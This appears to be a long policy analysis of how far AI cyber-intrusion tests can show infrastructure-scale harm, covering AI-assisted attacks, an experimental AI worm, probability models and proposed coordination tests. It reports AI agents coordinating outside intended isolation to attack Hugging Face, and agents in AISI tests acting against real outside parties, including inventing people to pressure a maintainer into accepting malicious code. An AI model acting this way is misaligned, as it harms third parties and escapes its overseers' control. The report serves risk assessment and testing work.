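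The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest next steps inside a victim's network. With this help, the attacker stole the complete database of account passwords at several organisations. Amazon thinks such an operation would previously have required a larger and more skilled team.

Even with AI help, the attacker struggled with hard targets. The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against patched software and closed ports, and Amazon says the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. The attacker moved on when defences were better. Doing so barely hinders a mass attacker, but someone who needed to get into one particular power company would have been stuck.

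### An experimental AI worm

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. NotPetya spread with a fixed set of methods, so patches and separate passwords could stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes an experimental worm whose copies use a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and anyone can download it, so no AI company could cut off the worm's access to it.

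The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The paper gives the share under control as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Of 954 individual attempts, 346 succeeded, or 36%. The researchers report 44% because they leave out attempts in which the worm never found the right flaw.

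The worm did much better than its individual attempts because its copies cooperated. Each copy reserved a machine before attacking it, so no two worked on the same one at once, and the copies shared any passwords they found. When a copy failed, another could try later with a different approach.

The network was unusually easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one flaw on every machine, nobody defended the network, and the worm came with ready-made tools for copying itself. They deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The experiment shows that even a fairly small model can keep spreading without human direction. It does not show how far the model would get in a company that defends its network.

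The worm's goal was to take over as many machines as possible, no matter which ones. However well its copies worked together, this was a mass attack, because the researchers did not ask it to cause damage that would combine across machines.

### How agents shared work against Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more elaborate cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR sorted this material with AI models that it describes as often unreliable, so its breakdowns are approximate.

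At first the agents mostly asked one another questions, but later they mostly shared findings and ideas and organised themselves into projects of dozens or hundreds of agents. One agent became an organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this organiser.

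According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents divided the work without being told to. Some looked for flaws, some searched for passwords, and others concentrated on communication. They also adopted one another's goals. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own assigned tasks because the results would help the other agents.

The group could change direction quickly, without the meetings a human team of that size would have needed. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and after another agent reproduced it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

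The cooperation was also messy. Agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared equipment, but OpenAI quotes one complaining that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped or distracted the agents. Activity fell sharply on 12 July after many runs had ended, including those of all the main organisers METR had identified. METR also attributes the fall to a lack of useful results.

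All of this was aimed at essentially one victim. The agents came closest to coordinating their timing when one told the others to hold while it prepared to copy some data, which OpenAI reports they did. Striking many organisations simultaneously would be much harder, because one early attack could warn the rest. If 30 agents each independently had a 98% chance of waiting for the signal, all 30 would wait only about 55% of the time.

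### Three named targets or any three of thirty

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a company, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. An attacker who needs to break into three specific companies, with one attempt at each, succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

A mass attacker tries thirty companies and succeeds if it gets into at least three. It fails only if it gets into none, one or two, and the probabilities of those outcomes are about 0.002%, 0.03% and 0.18%. The attacker therefore succeeds about 99.8% of the time, and gets into nine companies on average. The two attackers use the same model, with the same score on any test of a single intrusion.

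A better model helps an attacker who needs all three named companies much more than it helps the mass attacker. If the success rate per target doubles from 30% to 60%, the chance of breaching all three rises eightfold, to 21.6%, while the mass attacker was already almost certain to succeed.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each try has a 30% chance of success, ten independent tries at each of the three companies give about a 97% chance of getting into a given company (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and about a 92% chance of getting into all three. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per solve on Zero Energy, thirty tries would cost about $5,000.

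This assumes that failures go unnoticed. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting defenders who then lock the attacker out for good, an attacker with unlimited tries still gets into a given company only 68% of the time (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)). The chance of getting into all three is then 32%, so an attacker with named targets can't guarantee success by running more copies.

### Shared equipment and shared defenders

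Real targets are rarely independent. Suppose all thirty companies use the same remote-access product, set up by one contractor with one password, and there is a 30% chance that the attacker has that password. The attacker can then breach either all of the companies or none. Compared with independent targets that each have a 30% chance of being breached, the chance of breaching three named companies rises from 2.7% to 30%, while the chance of breaching at least three of the thirty falls from 99.8% to 30%. A shared weakness therefore helps the coordinated attacker and makes the mass attacker's results less certain.

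| Assumption | All three named companies fall | At least three of thirty fall |
|---|---|---|
| One independent try each, 30% success | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| One independent try each, 60% success | 21.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten independent tries each, 30% success | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 20% chance of locking the attacker out | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| One shared password, which the attacker has 30% of the time | 30% | 30% |

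The Polish farms were much closer to the bottom row than to the top. CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given access to many sites. Where the administrator password on the operators' computer differed from the usual one, the attacker failed to guess it and left the computer undamaged.

Connections between sites can also let an attacker who compromises one reach others. The attacker reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company ran for its equipment. A configuration mistake let any device on that network contact any other, and a controller at the plant still had its default password. CERT Polska found that such networks were commonly set up this way in Poland. The attacker's attempts to log in to the plant's own firewall failed, but the attacker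 already had access to the plant's network.

The compromises in the mass attack on FortiGate devices also show some signs of depending on one another. AWS found groups of compromised devices that each seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a service provider looking after several customers. The 600 devices therefore do not represent 600 separate victims, and they are not 600 independent successes either, since one password may have worked for a whole group.

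When targets share a defender, one discovered intrusion can warn all of them, so an attacker who needs surprise has a good reason to choose few targets. Suppose each hidden intrusion has an independent 10% chance of being discovered before the day of the strike. Three intrusions would all stay secret 73% of the time, but thirty would do so only 4% of the time.

A defender who can see many sites can spot a possible attack that staff at one site miss, as happened in Poland. Staff at the smaller plant assumed that a maintenance contractor had stopped the turbine by mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated the stoppage as a possible attack. By then the strike was over, so the shared knowledge helped explain the attack but not prevent it.

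Detection software that many companies use can also be a weakness they share. If thirty companies rely on the same software and it misses the attacker's tool at one of them, it will probably miss it at all thirty.

### What cheap copies change

Cheap copies of a model let an attacker make more attempts. They also let a small group work inside many networks at once and pass on a discovery within minutes. In Ukraine in 2015, human attackers operated the control screens of three power companies at about the same time. An attacker with enough capable agents could in principle put one at every screen in thirty companies, so the number of skilled operators may no longer limit the scale of an attack.

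Copies of one model, however, are not fully independent attempts, because they have learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, even if they sometimes take different approaches. Guan and colleagues' worm spread more slowly over the week as only the harder machines remained. The 92% figure for ten tries at each company is therefore too high, even if nobody notices the failures.

Running more copies of a model also doesn't give an attacker the information needed to choose targets. To black out a region, an attacker has to know how much spare capacity it has, which lines carry the load, and which sites the operators could do without. Some of this is public, but much of it is not. If a model picks thirty farms that the grid can spare, another thousand copies will make the attacks on those farms more reliable but won't black out the region. In the GTG-1002 case, people chose the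 targets.

Software has long been able to start many attacks in the same second, so extra copies of an AI model add little to that part of timing. Choosing the right day takes judgement. The attacker has to know when demand is high and reserves are low, and still have working access to every target on that day. The attack in Poland came during a cold spell shortly before New Year's Eve, which suggests that the attacker may have considered the timing, but they had access to the wrong systems.

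The hardest thing to learn is probably how systems depend on one another. Two substations may each be able to carry the other's load, so a city loses power only if both fail. A phone company may look irrelevant even though repair crews rely on it. A more capable model might work out these dependencies from engineering documents, and an attacker who has stolen those documents would be in a much better position. Both advantages come from better knowledge of the targets rather than from running more copies of the model.

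### A multi-target test

A test of coordination would need a simulated region instead of a single company. It might have twelve organisations, such as power distributors, a gas supplier, a phone company, a hospital group and several irrelevant firms. Each would have its own network and staff. A model of the region's services would calculate what fails, and for how long, when an attacker disables something. The tester would build in spare capacity and backups, so that most single attacks caused little harm and only some combinations caused a lot.

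The tester would give the AI agents a goal for the region, such as cutting off power to its hospitals for a day, but no list of targets. The tester would also cap the number of copies and the total budget. A few of the organisations would share a supplier or a password, and one defender would pass on warnings after, say, an hour.

Building this would take a lot of work, since even Zero Energy, which has only one company, took AISI five months. A tester could start with a simpler version that has no real networks, in which the agents choose targets and a computer randomly determines whether each intrusion succeeds. This would measure only planning. The tester could then add detailed networks for the few organisations that matter most.

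The score should separate combined harm from the sum of separate harms. Let E(all) be the hours of service lost when every successful attack takes effect, and E(i) the hours lost when only attack i does. The gain from coordination is then

G = E(all) − [E(1) + E(2) + … + E(n)].

The tester can calculate this by replaying the simulation with one attack at a time. Suppose the agents disable two substations and a phone company. Separately, the attacks cause 0, 0 and 5 hours of lost service, but together they cause 65, so G is 60. If a mass attacker disrupts ten unrelated firms for three hours each, the attacks cause 30 hours of harm whether they are run together or separately, so G is zero. The tester should report the total as well, since those 30 hours are real harm.

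G also depends on how many intrusions succeed, so a low value could have several causes. The tester could find out which by repeating the exercise with one kind of help at a time.

| Help given | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| A list of the targets that matter | The model could break in but chose badly |
| The best time to strike | The model struck when the region had capacity to spare |
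| A working login at each important target | Intrusion was the bottleneck |
| Ten times as many copies | The number of attempts was the bottleneck |
| A channel for the copies to communicate | Cooperation matters, as well as numbers |

A team of human experts should also attempt the exercise, as in the persistence test. The tester should record how often an attack at one site alerted the defenders at another, because a plan that works only when nobody shares warnings would be fragile in practice.

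It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. The military range that Balassone and colleagues used joins two organisations, but it is scored on control of machines, not the combined loss of a service. Guan and colleagues say they had to build their own network because no suitable infrastructure existed for testing AI worms. They plan to release it, which will make it easier to study how copies spread and share information. But the network represents one company, and the main results count flaws found and machines captured, so a worm that took 25 unimportant machines would outscore one that took the three a city depends on.

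## What intrusion tests can and cannot show about infrastructure-scale harm

Published tests give good evidence about a model's skill at intrusion, some evidence about its handling of industrial equipment, and very little about its ability to stay hidden for months or coordinate attacks on several organisations. Developers and regulators still have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they must rely mostly on intrusion results.

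### From the threshold to the test

The argument against relying on intrusion test results is that some thresholds are defined by infrastructure-scale harm, and causing that harm usually takes more than skill at intrusion. A test for such a threshold should cover everything the harm requires, so intrusion tests alone cannot show that a model has crossed it.

The first premise holds for SB 53's billion-dollar incident, for Google's "severe scale" and for the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It doesn't hold for the zero-day exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical level, because that condition describes a skill. An exploit test can show directly that a model meets it, so OpenAI could rate Astra Critical without testing it on a utility. The argument applies to that rating only if someone reads it as a finding that Astra could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of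 damage.

The second premise is usually true, but not always. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that an attacker on industrial systems needs the skill of a hacker and the knowledge of an industrial engineer. That is convincing for an attack meant to keep a region without power, but less so for one that causes a loss of around a billion dollars, since an ordinary intrusion at a chokepoint can do that.

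Worms are another exception. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts to suppose that the AI capability behind such worms was widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the study stresses that the figures are very uncertain. If the experts are roughly right, though, a capability that requires no industrial knowledge and that testers can measure on ordinary office computers would make another loss on the scale of NotPetya much more likely.

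The third premise matches the advice in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers should typically begin with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and state which tools, skills and resources an attack would require. They should also state how capable the attacker is, from a novice to an organised group that pursues its targets for years. A model only needs to supply the skills the attacker lacks, so the attacker's ability changes what a test has to cover. A better version of the premise is that somebody should have evidence about every skill the attack takes, which could come from several tests or from what intelligence agencies know about a particular group.

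With that change, the argument still supports a modest conclusion, which is that an intrusion test alone can't prove a model is capable of infrastructure-scale harm. That doesn't mean a model with a high score is safe or that its developer should delay adding safeguards.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

An attack that depends on the model to break in will fail if the model can't, however much the model knows about power stations. If the model can break in, the attack must still meet its other requirements. Failure at intrusion is therefore stronger evidence that such an attack would fail than success is that it would work.

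The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could black out a region. A model that could do this would pass a good intrusion test 95% of the time, and half of the models that couldn't would also pass. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass would raise the tester's estimate to about 17%, and a failure would lower it to about 1%.

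- After a pass, the chance is (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 17%.
- After a failure, it is (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1%.

A pass also becomes less informative as models improve. If 90% of the models that couldn't cause a blackout pass the test, a pass raises the estimated chance that a model could cause one only from 10% to 10.5%. Easy capture-the-flag tasks are probably close to this point, since nearly every new model from a leading developer solves them.

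### When a failure misleads

The 1% figure assumes that a capable model almost always passes. If a small budget, poor agent software or refusals meant that a capable model passed 60% of the time, a failure would lower the tester's estimate only slightly, from 10% to about 8%.

A limit on commands can keep a test from showing whether a model could carry out a long attack. In an early 2025 test reported in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private capture-the-flag challenges, with 30 commands for each. The model solved 11, and the researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They were probably right about that model. But the same limit would stop any model from finishing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, even if it needed only one command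 per step.

Also, a model that fails alone may succeed with a person's help. A cyber range records the same failure whether the model understood nothing or got stuck on one configuration file that a competent administrator would have fixed in a minute.

Some attackers don't need a model to get them in. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into networks and sell the logins, and some industrial controllers are exposed to the internet with default passwords. A model that fails every intrusion test might still be dangerous in the hands of attackers who get in these ways if it can provide detailed information about turbines. Failure at intrusion therefore rules out a harm only from attackers who would rely on the model to break in, and only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed.

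### Attackers who already have the other skills

A state's hackers may already know how to stay hidden, handle industrial equipment and coordinate a strike. If getting in is the only step that holds them back, an intrusion test measures the ability they lack, and the argument above does not apply to them.

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack on a regional grid needs access to the operators' networks, persistence until the chosen day, an effect on the OT, and coordination across enough sites to use up the grid's reserves. Each figure in the table is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

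| Attacker | Access | Persistence | OT effect | Coordination | Whole attack | With perfect access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.54% | 0.60% |
| State group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.84% | 39.2% |

The novice is more likely than the state group to gain access because the novice already uses a model that is excellent at breaking in, and because the novice targets the region's worst-protected companies. The state group works without such a model and has picked well-defended targets.

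Making a step certain to succeed multiplies the whole attack's chance of success by 1/p, where p is the step's current chance of success. Guaranteed access would multiply the novice's chance by 1/0.9, an 11% increase, and the state group's by 1/0.2, a fivefold increase. Guaranteed persistence would help the novice much more, raising the whole attack's chance of success from 0.54% to 5.4%.

Suppose a new model is no better at breaking in but raises the novice's other three figures to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The attack would succeed about 16% of the time, thirty times as often as before, but an intrusion test would give the two models the same score.

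Low odds can still add up. If a thousand novices each made one attempt, they would succeed 5.4 times on average, while five state groups would succeed 0.4 times. With perfect access, the novices would succeed 6 times and the state groups about 2. In this example the novices are the larger threat throughout, yet better access adds more risk through five state groups than through a thousand novices. (In reality, the utilities would tighten their security long before the thousandth attempt.)

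The steps may also affect one another. An attacker who can break in again at will has less need to stay hidden, so perfect access might also raise the novice's persistence from 0.1 to 0.5. The whole attack would then succeed 3% of the time, and the novice would have gained proportionally about as much as the state group. A tester who treats the steps as independent could underrate a big improvement in intrusion.

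It is uncertain whether access is the state groups' bottleneck. In the attacks that became public, they had usually got in, and something went wrong later. Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 attack on a Saudi oil and gas plant in which a mistake in the malware made the safety system shut the plant down. Without that mistake, the attackers could have caused physical damage. The malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv was meant to disable the grid's protective features but failed to. The attacker in Poland in 2025 got into some thirty energy sites without cutting off any customers. But a group that never gets into a well-defended grid operator leaves little to investigate, so the public cases make access look easier than it is.

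Even if a group does lack access, the model helps only if it adds to what the group's own hackers can do. If the model alone had a 30% chance of getting in, the group had a 20% chance, and the two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 44% of the time. That would raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 8% to 17%. But success on cyber ranges without defenders doesn't show that a model has a 30% chance against a well-run grid operator.

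So the objection is partly right. A strong result on a hardened, defended network could show that a model makes an infrastructure attack by a particular state much more likely, if there is also good evidence that the state has everything else the attack requires. That evidence comes from intelligence work, and no test of the model can replace it.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to choose tests based on which parts of an attack cost attackers the most. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a typical basket of goods, and the method similarly tracks how far AI lowers the cost of each attack in a typical set.

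They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and filled the basket with seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of exploiting websites. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type and chose tests of those. The last stage would use the test results to score how much the model cuts the cost of the attacks in the basket.

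To check the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the days of labour and other spending needed to repeat each phase of thirteen famous attacks, including the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, NotPetya, and Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They assumed a median Google specialist would do the work without AI. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

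| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came for) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing captured machines) | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

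On these averages, making any single phase free would not make attacks dramatically cheaper. The same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1/0.64) if AI made weaponisation free, and only 1.1 times as many if it made exploitation free. A model would have to help with several phases to cut the cost dramatically, which is a good reason to test more than exploits.

Actions on objectives cost an average of $525,000 across the thirteen attacks, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 operation in which spies entered many organisations through one software maker's updates. Most of the effort in that campaign evidently came after the spies got in, and an index based on ordinary attacks would mostly miss that effort.

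The framework also provides little information about industrial attacks. Only two of the thirteen, the Ukrainian blackout and Stuxnet, were attacks on industrial equipment, and none of the seven types in the basket involves industrial control. Measuring costs in money is awkward too, because it assumes the attacker can buy any missing skill. A month of a power engineer's time might cost the same as a programmer's, but a criminal could find the engineer far harder to hire.

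Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on evading detection and similar skills, its best category, and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, its worst. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that testers were neglecting evasion and persistence. Eighteen months later, Irregular's short tests of GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern, with evasion as the model's weakest skill. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, although the same company (called Pattern Labs in 2025) supplied both sets. Still, it suggests that a list of the steps where AI helps most can go out of date within two years.

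### SaferAI's risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, estimates the harm to victims in dollars. For each type of attack, it uses the earlier formula for expected loss (attempts × chance of success × loss per success), but splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of tries each one makes.

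An attack's chance of success is the product of conditional probabilities, one for each tactic it needs from MITRE's list of fourteen, as in the example of the novice and the state group.

The researchers first estimate a baseline without useful AI, using incident data and expert review. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies paid the finders. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible damage.

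*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for building and quantifying scenarios of harm. An estimate of expected yearly damage, with a range around it, is much closer to the wording of a law like SB 53 than a benchmark score is, although SB 53 counts damage per incident, not per year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, also proposes modelling cyber risk with Bayesian networks, the system of linked probabilities that SaferAI uses.

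SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fake invoices to a top state agency stealing weapons designs. In two of them, a leading state-level group sabotages an electricity company. In the larger of these, attackers open breakers at about 30 substations in three grid regions, and about a million customers lose 3 to 5 gigawatts of supply. At $25,000 per megawatt-hour, the value used earlier for Ukraine, losing 4 gigawatts would cost about $100 million an hour. Losses would reach $1 billion after ten hours, but $200 billion only after 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Even this scenario therefore models harm on the scale described in SB 53, and falls far short of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

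In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In all nine, expected damage was higher with an AI that could solve every benchmark task than with the 2025 AI. There was no indication in SaferAI's results that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or that one of the four factors drives the increase. Better AI drew more additional attackers to the large electricity company than to the small one, but added fewer successful attacks on the large one. AI has improved a lot since late 2025, so the results for an AI that solves every task are probably the better guide to the present.

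The weakest part of the work is the source of its estimates. The researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the AI's. No panel of human experts has provided the same comparison for the attacks on the grid, for which there is much less data.

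The results can also be artefacts of the method. For example, the expected damage from the state agency stealing weapons designs fell when the agency had 2025 AI. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might slow such an agency down, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

In the larger electricity scenario, the simulated experts said that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that solved every benchmark task probably could. This implies that exploits are the state group's bottleneck, which is also the premise of the objection about state attackers. But the benchmarks contain little besides puzzles and software flaws, so the experts had no evidence about industrial skill. MITRE's tactics include persistence but no separate step for understanding a plant or timing the strikes on thirty substations.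 Both must fall within broader steps, so a reader can't tell how much the result depends on them.

In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum discussion of the method, one commenter doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, and guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. A respondent accepted that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation, and promised to add evidence such as cyber ranges and records of real incidents. Asking experts directly may well produce better totals, but breaking the estimate into steps lets people who disagree about the total find the step they disagree about, and lets testers see which steps lack test evidence.

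Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The structure is more useful than the figures.

### Warnings that come too late

Another objection is that even if the argument is right, following it would be dangerous because the tests would take too long. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a proper test of persistence would run for 90 days, which makes about eight months in total. If AISI's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months still held, the length of task that models can handle would more than triple in that time. If downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, anyone might be able to run a comparable model without safeguards before the testers had finished. Testers have even less time before a release. Ghanem said that AISI often has only a brief window to learn as much as it can about a new model.

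A developer doesn't need to establish that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards. In the earlier example, a pass raised the chance that a model could black out a region from 10% to 17%. Suppose that if the model can do this, somebody will use it to cause $5 billion of damage, and that safeguards costing $300 million would halve the loss. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance is above 12%, because 12% of the $2.5 billion they would save is $300 million. The pass raises the chance above 12%, so it justifies the safeguards even though the model probably can't cause a blackout.

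OpenAI's precautionary ratings follow much the same logic. One drawback of the policy is that safeguards against attackers also block some network defenders. Another is that if every strong intrusion score led to the highest rating, governments and customers would learn nothing from the rating about the scale of harm.

A developer could reduce that problem by reporting whether a threshold is ruled out, not ruled out, or established. An intrusion test can move a model from "ruled out" to "not ruled out" on the day of the result, and the developer can apply safeguards on that basis. It can then use the slower tests to decide whether to relax the safeguards or tighten them further. Testers can also build the ranges before the model exists, as AISI did with Zero Energy, so that construction doesn't delay any one release.

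### Cost, real equipment and spillover

Tests of whole campaigns would be expensive, and it would be unwise to let an AI experiment in a physical plant. Developers could lower the cost per model by sharing a test range. For example, a hypothetical $20 million range used to test 40 models would cost $500,000 per model. A government institute is a natural owner, since a single developer would have little reason to build a range its competitors could use.

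Simulation can replace much of the equipment. AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on its own servers, and Ghanem mentioned emulating the controllers to see whether an agent can affect them. But testers need more than one simulated plant. Cary and Cebul point out that two factories making the same product may have very different control systems, so a model that fails at one waterworks might succeed at another. Testers could simulate fewer plants by choosing common equipment, since ten companies held 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019.

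Spillover, in which a test causes harm outside its own network, is harder to deal with. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all, with open internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several cases came close to causing it.

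The causes are a concern for campaign tests. Some of the instructions were wrong, which led the agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, and a campaign against hardened organisations with working defenders is supposed to be nearly impossible. One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Agents in a coordination test are meant to cooperate, so a tester would find it harder to notice when they had started cooperating outside the test environment.

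AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, monitor runs as they happen, and check that the intended route works. Closing the network entirely is safer and doesn't have to ruin a test, since both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range without the internet. But a closed network makes a model look weaker if a real attacker would use the internet to read manuals or look up new flaws. Testers could partly make up for this by putting a frozen copy of useful websites inside the range.

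These measures make campaign tests feasible, but the tests remain incomplete. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic study of how much AI helps the best state hackers attack their real targets. For those attackers, assessors will always have to combine tests of separate skills with a judgement about what the attackers can already do.

### Which tests fit which harm

The table sets this out by scale of harm. "Rules out" applies only to the attacker in the same row, and only if testers removed the model's refusals and gave it large budgets and good agent software.

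| Scale of harm | Attacker | Tests needed | Evidence that rules it out | Evidence that establishes it | Tests that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at a weakly defended organisation | Novice or ordinary criminal | Ranges; uplift studies with novices | Repeated failure, alone and with a person helping | Repeated success, including the initial break-in | The Last Ones; AgentCyberRange |
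| Intrusion at a hardened, defended organisation | Skilled criminals or a state | Hardened range with human defenders | Repeated failure, even with expert help | Repeated success before defenders can remove the model | Zero Energy, without defenders; some of Irregular's tests |
| Loss of about $1 billion through a chokepoint or worm | Criminal group or a state | Intrusion tests at the level of a large supplier's defences; tests of spreading and of choosing targets | Failure at intrusion and spreading, if the attacker can't buy access | Success at both, with evidence that dependent firms could not keep working | Intrusion ranges; the experimental worm on its undefended network |
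| Short disruption of a physical service | Vandal at an exposed site; state at a grid company | Industrial range with a realistic process, safety systems and operators | Failure even when the model starts inside the control system with the engineering files | A physical effect that operators can't reverse at once | Cooling Tower; Booz Allen's laboratory; Frenos's planning test |
| Regional service lost for a week or more | State group | Intrusion, process knowledge, 90-day persistence and multi-target coordination | Failure at a step that the attacker can't do without the model | Success at every step the attacker lacks, with intelligence about the other steps | Partial tests of the first two; no known test of the whole |
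| Losses of hundreds of billions of dollars | State with several teams | All of the above, against several chokepoints while experts try to restore them | Evidence that services would recover quickly, or failure at a necessary step | Probably no test alone; test results combined with an economic model of the damage | None known |
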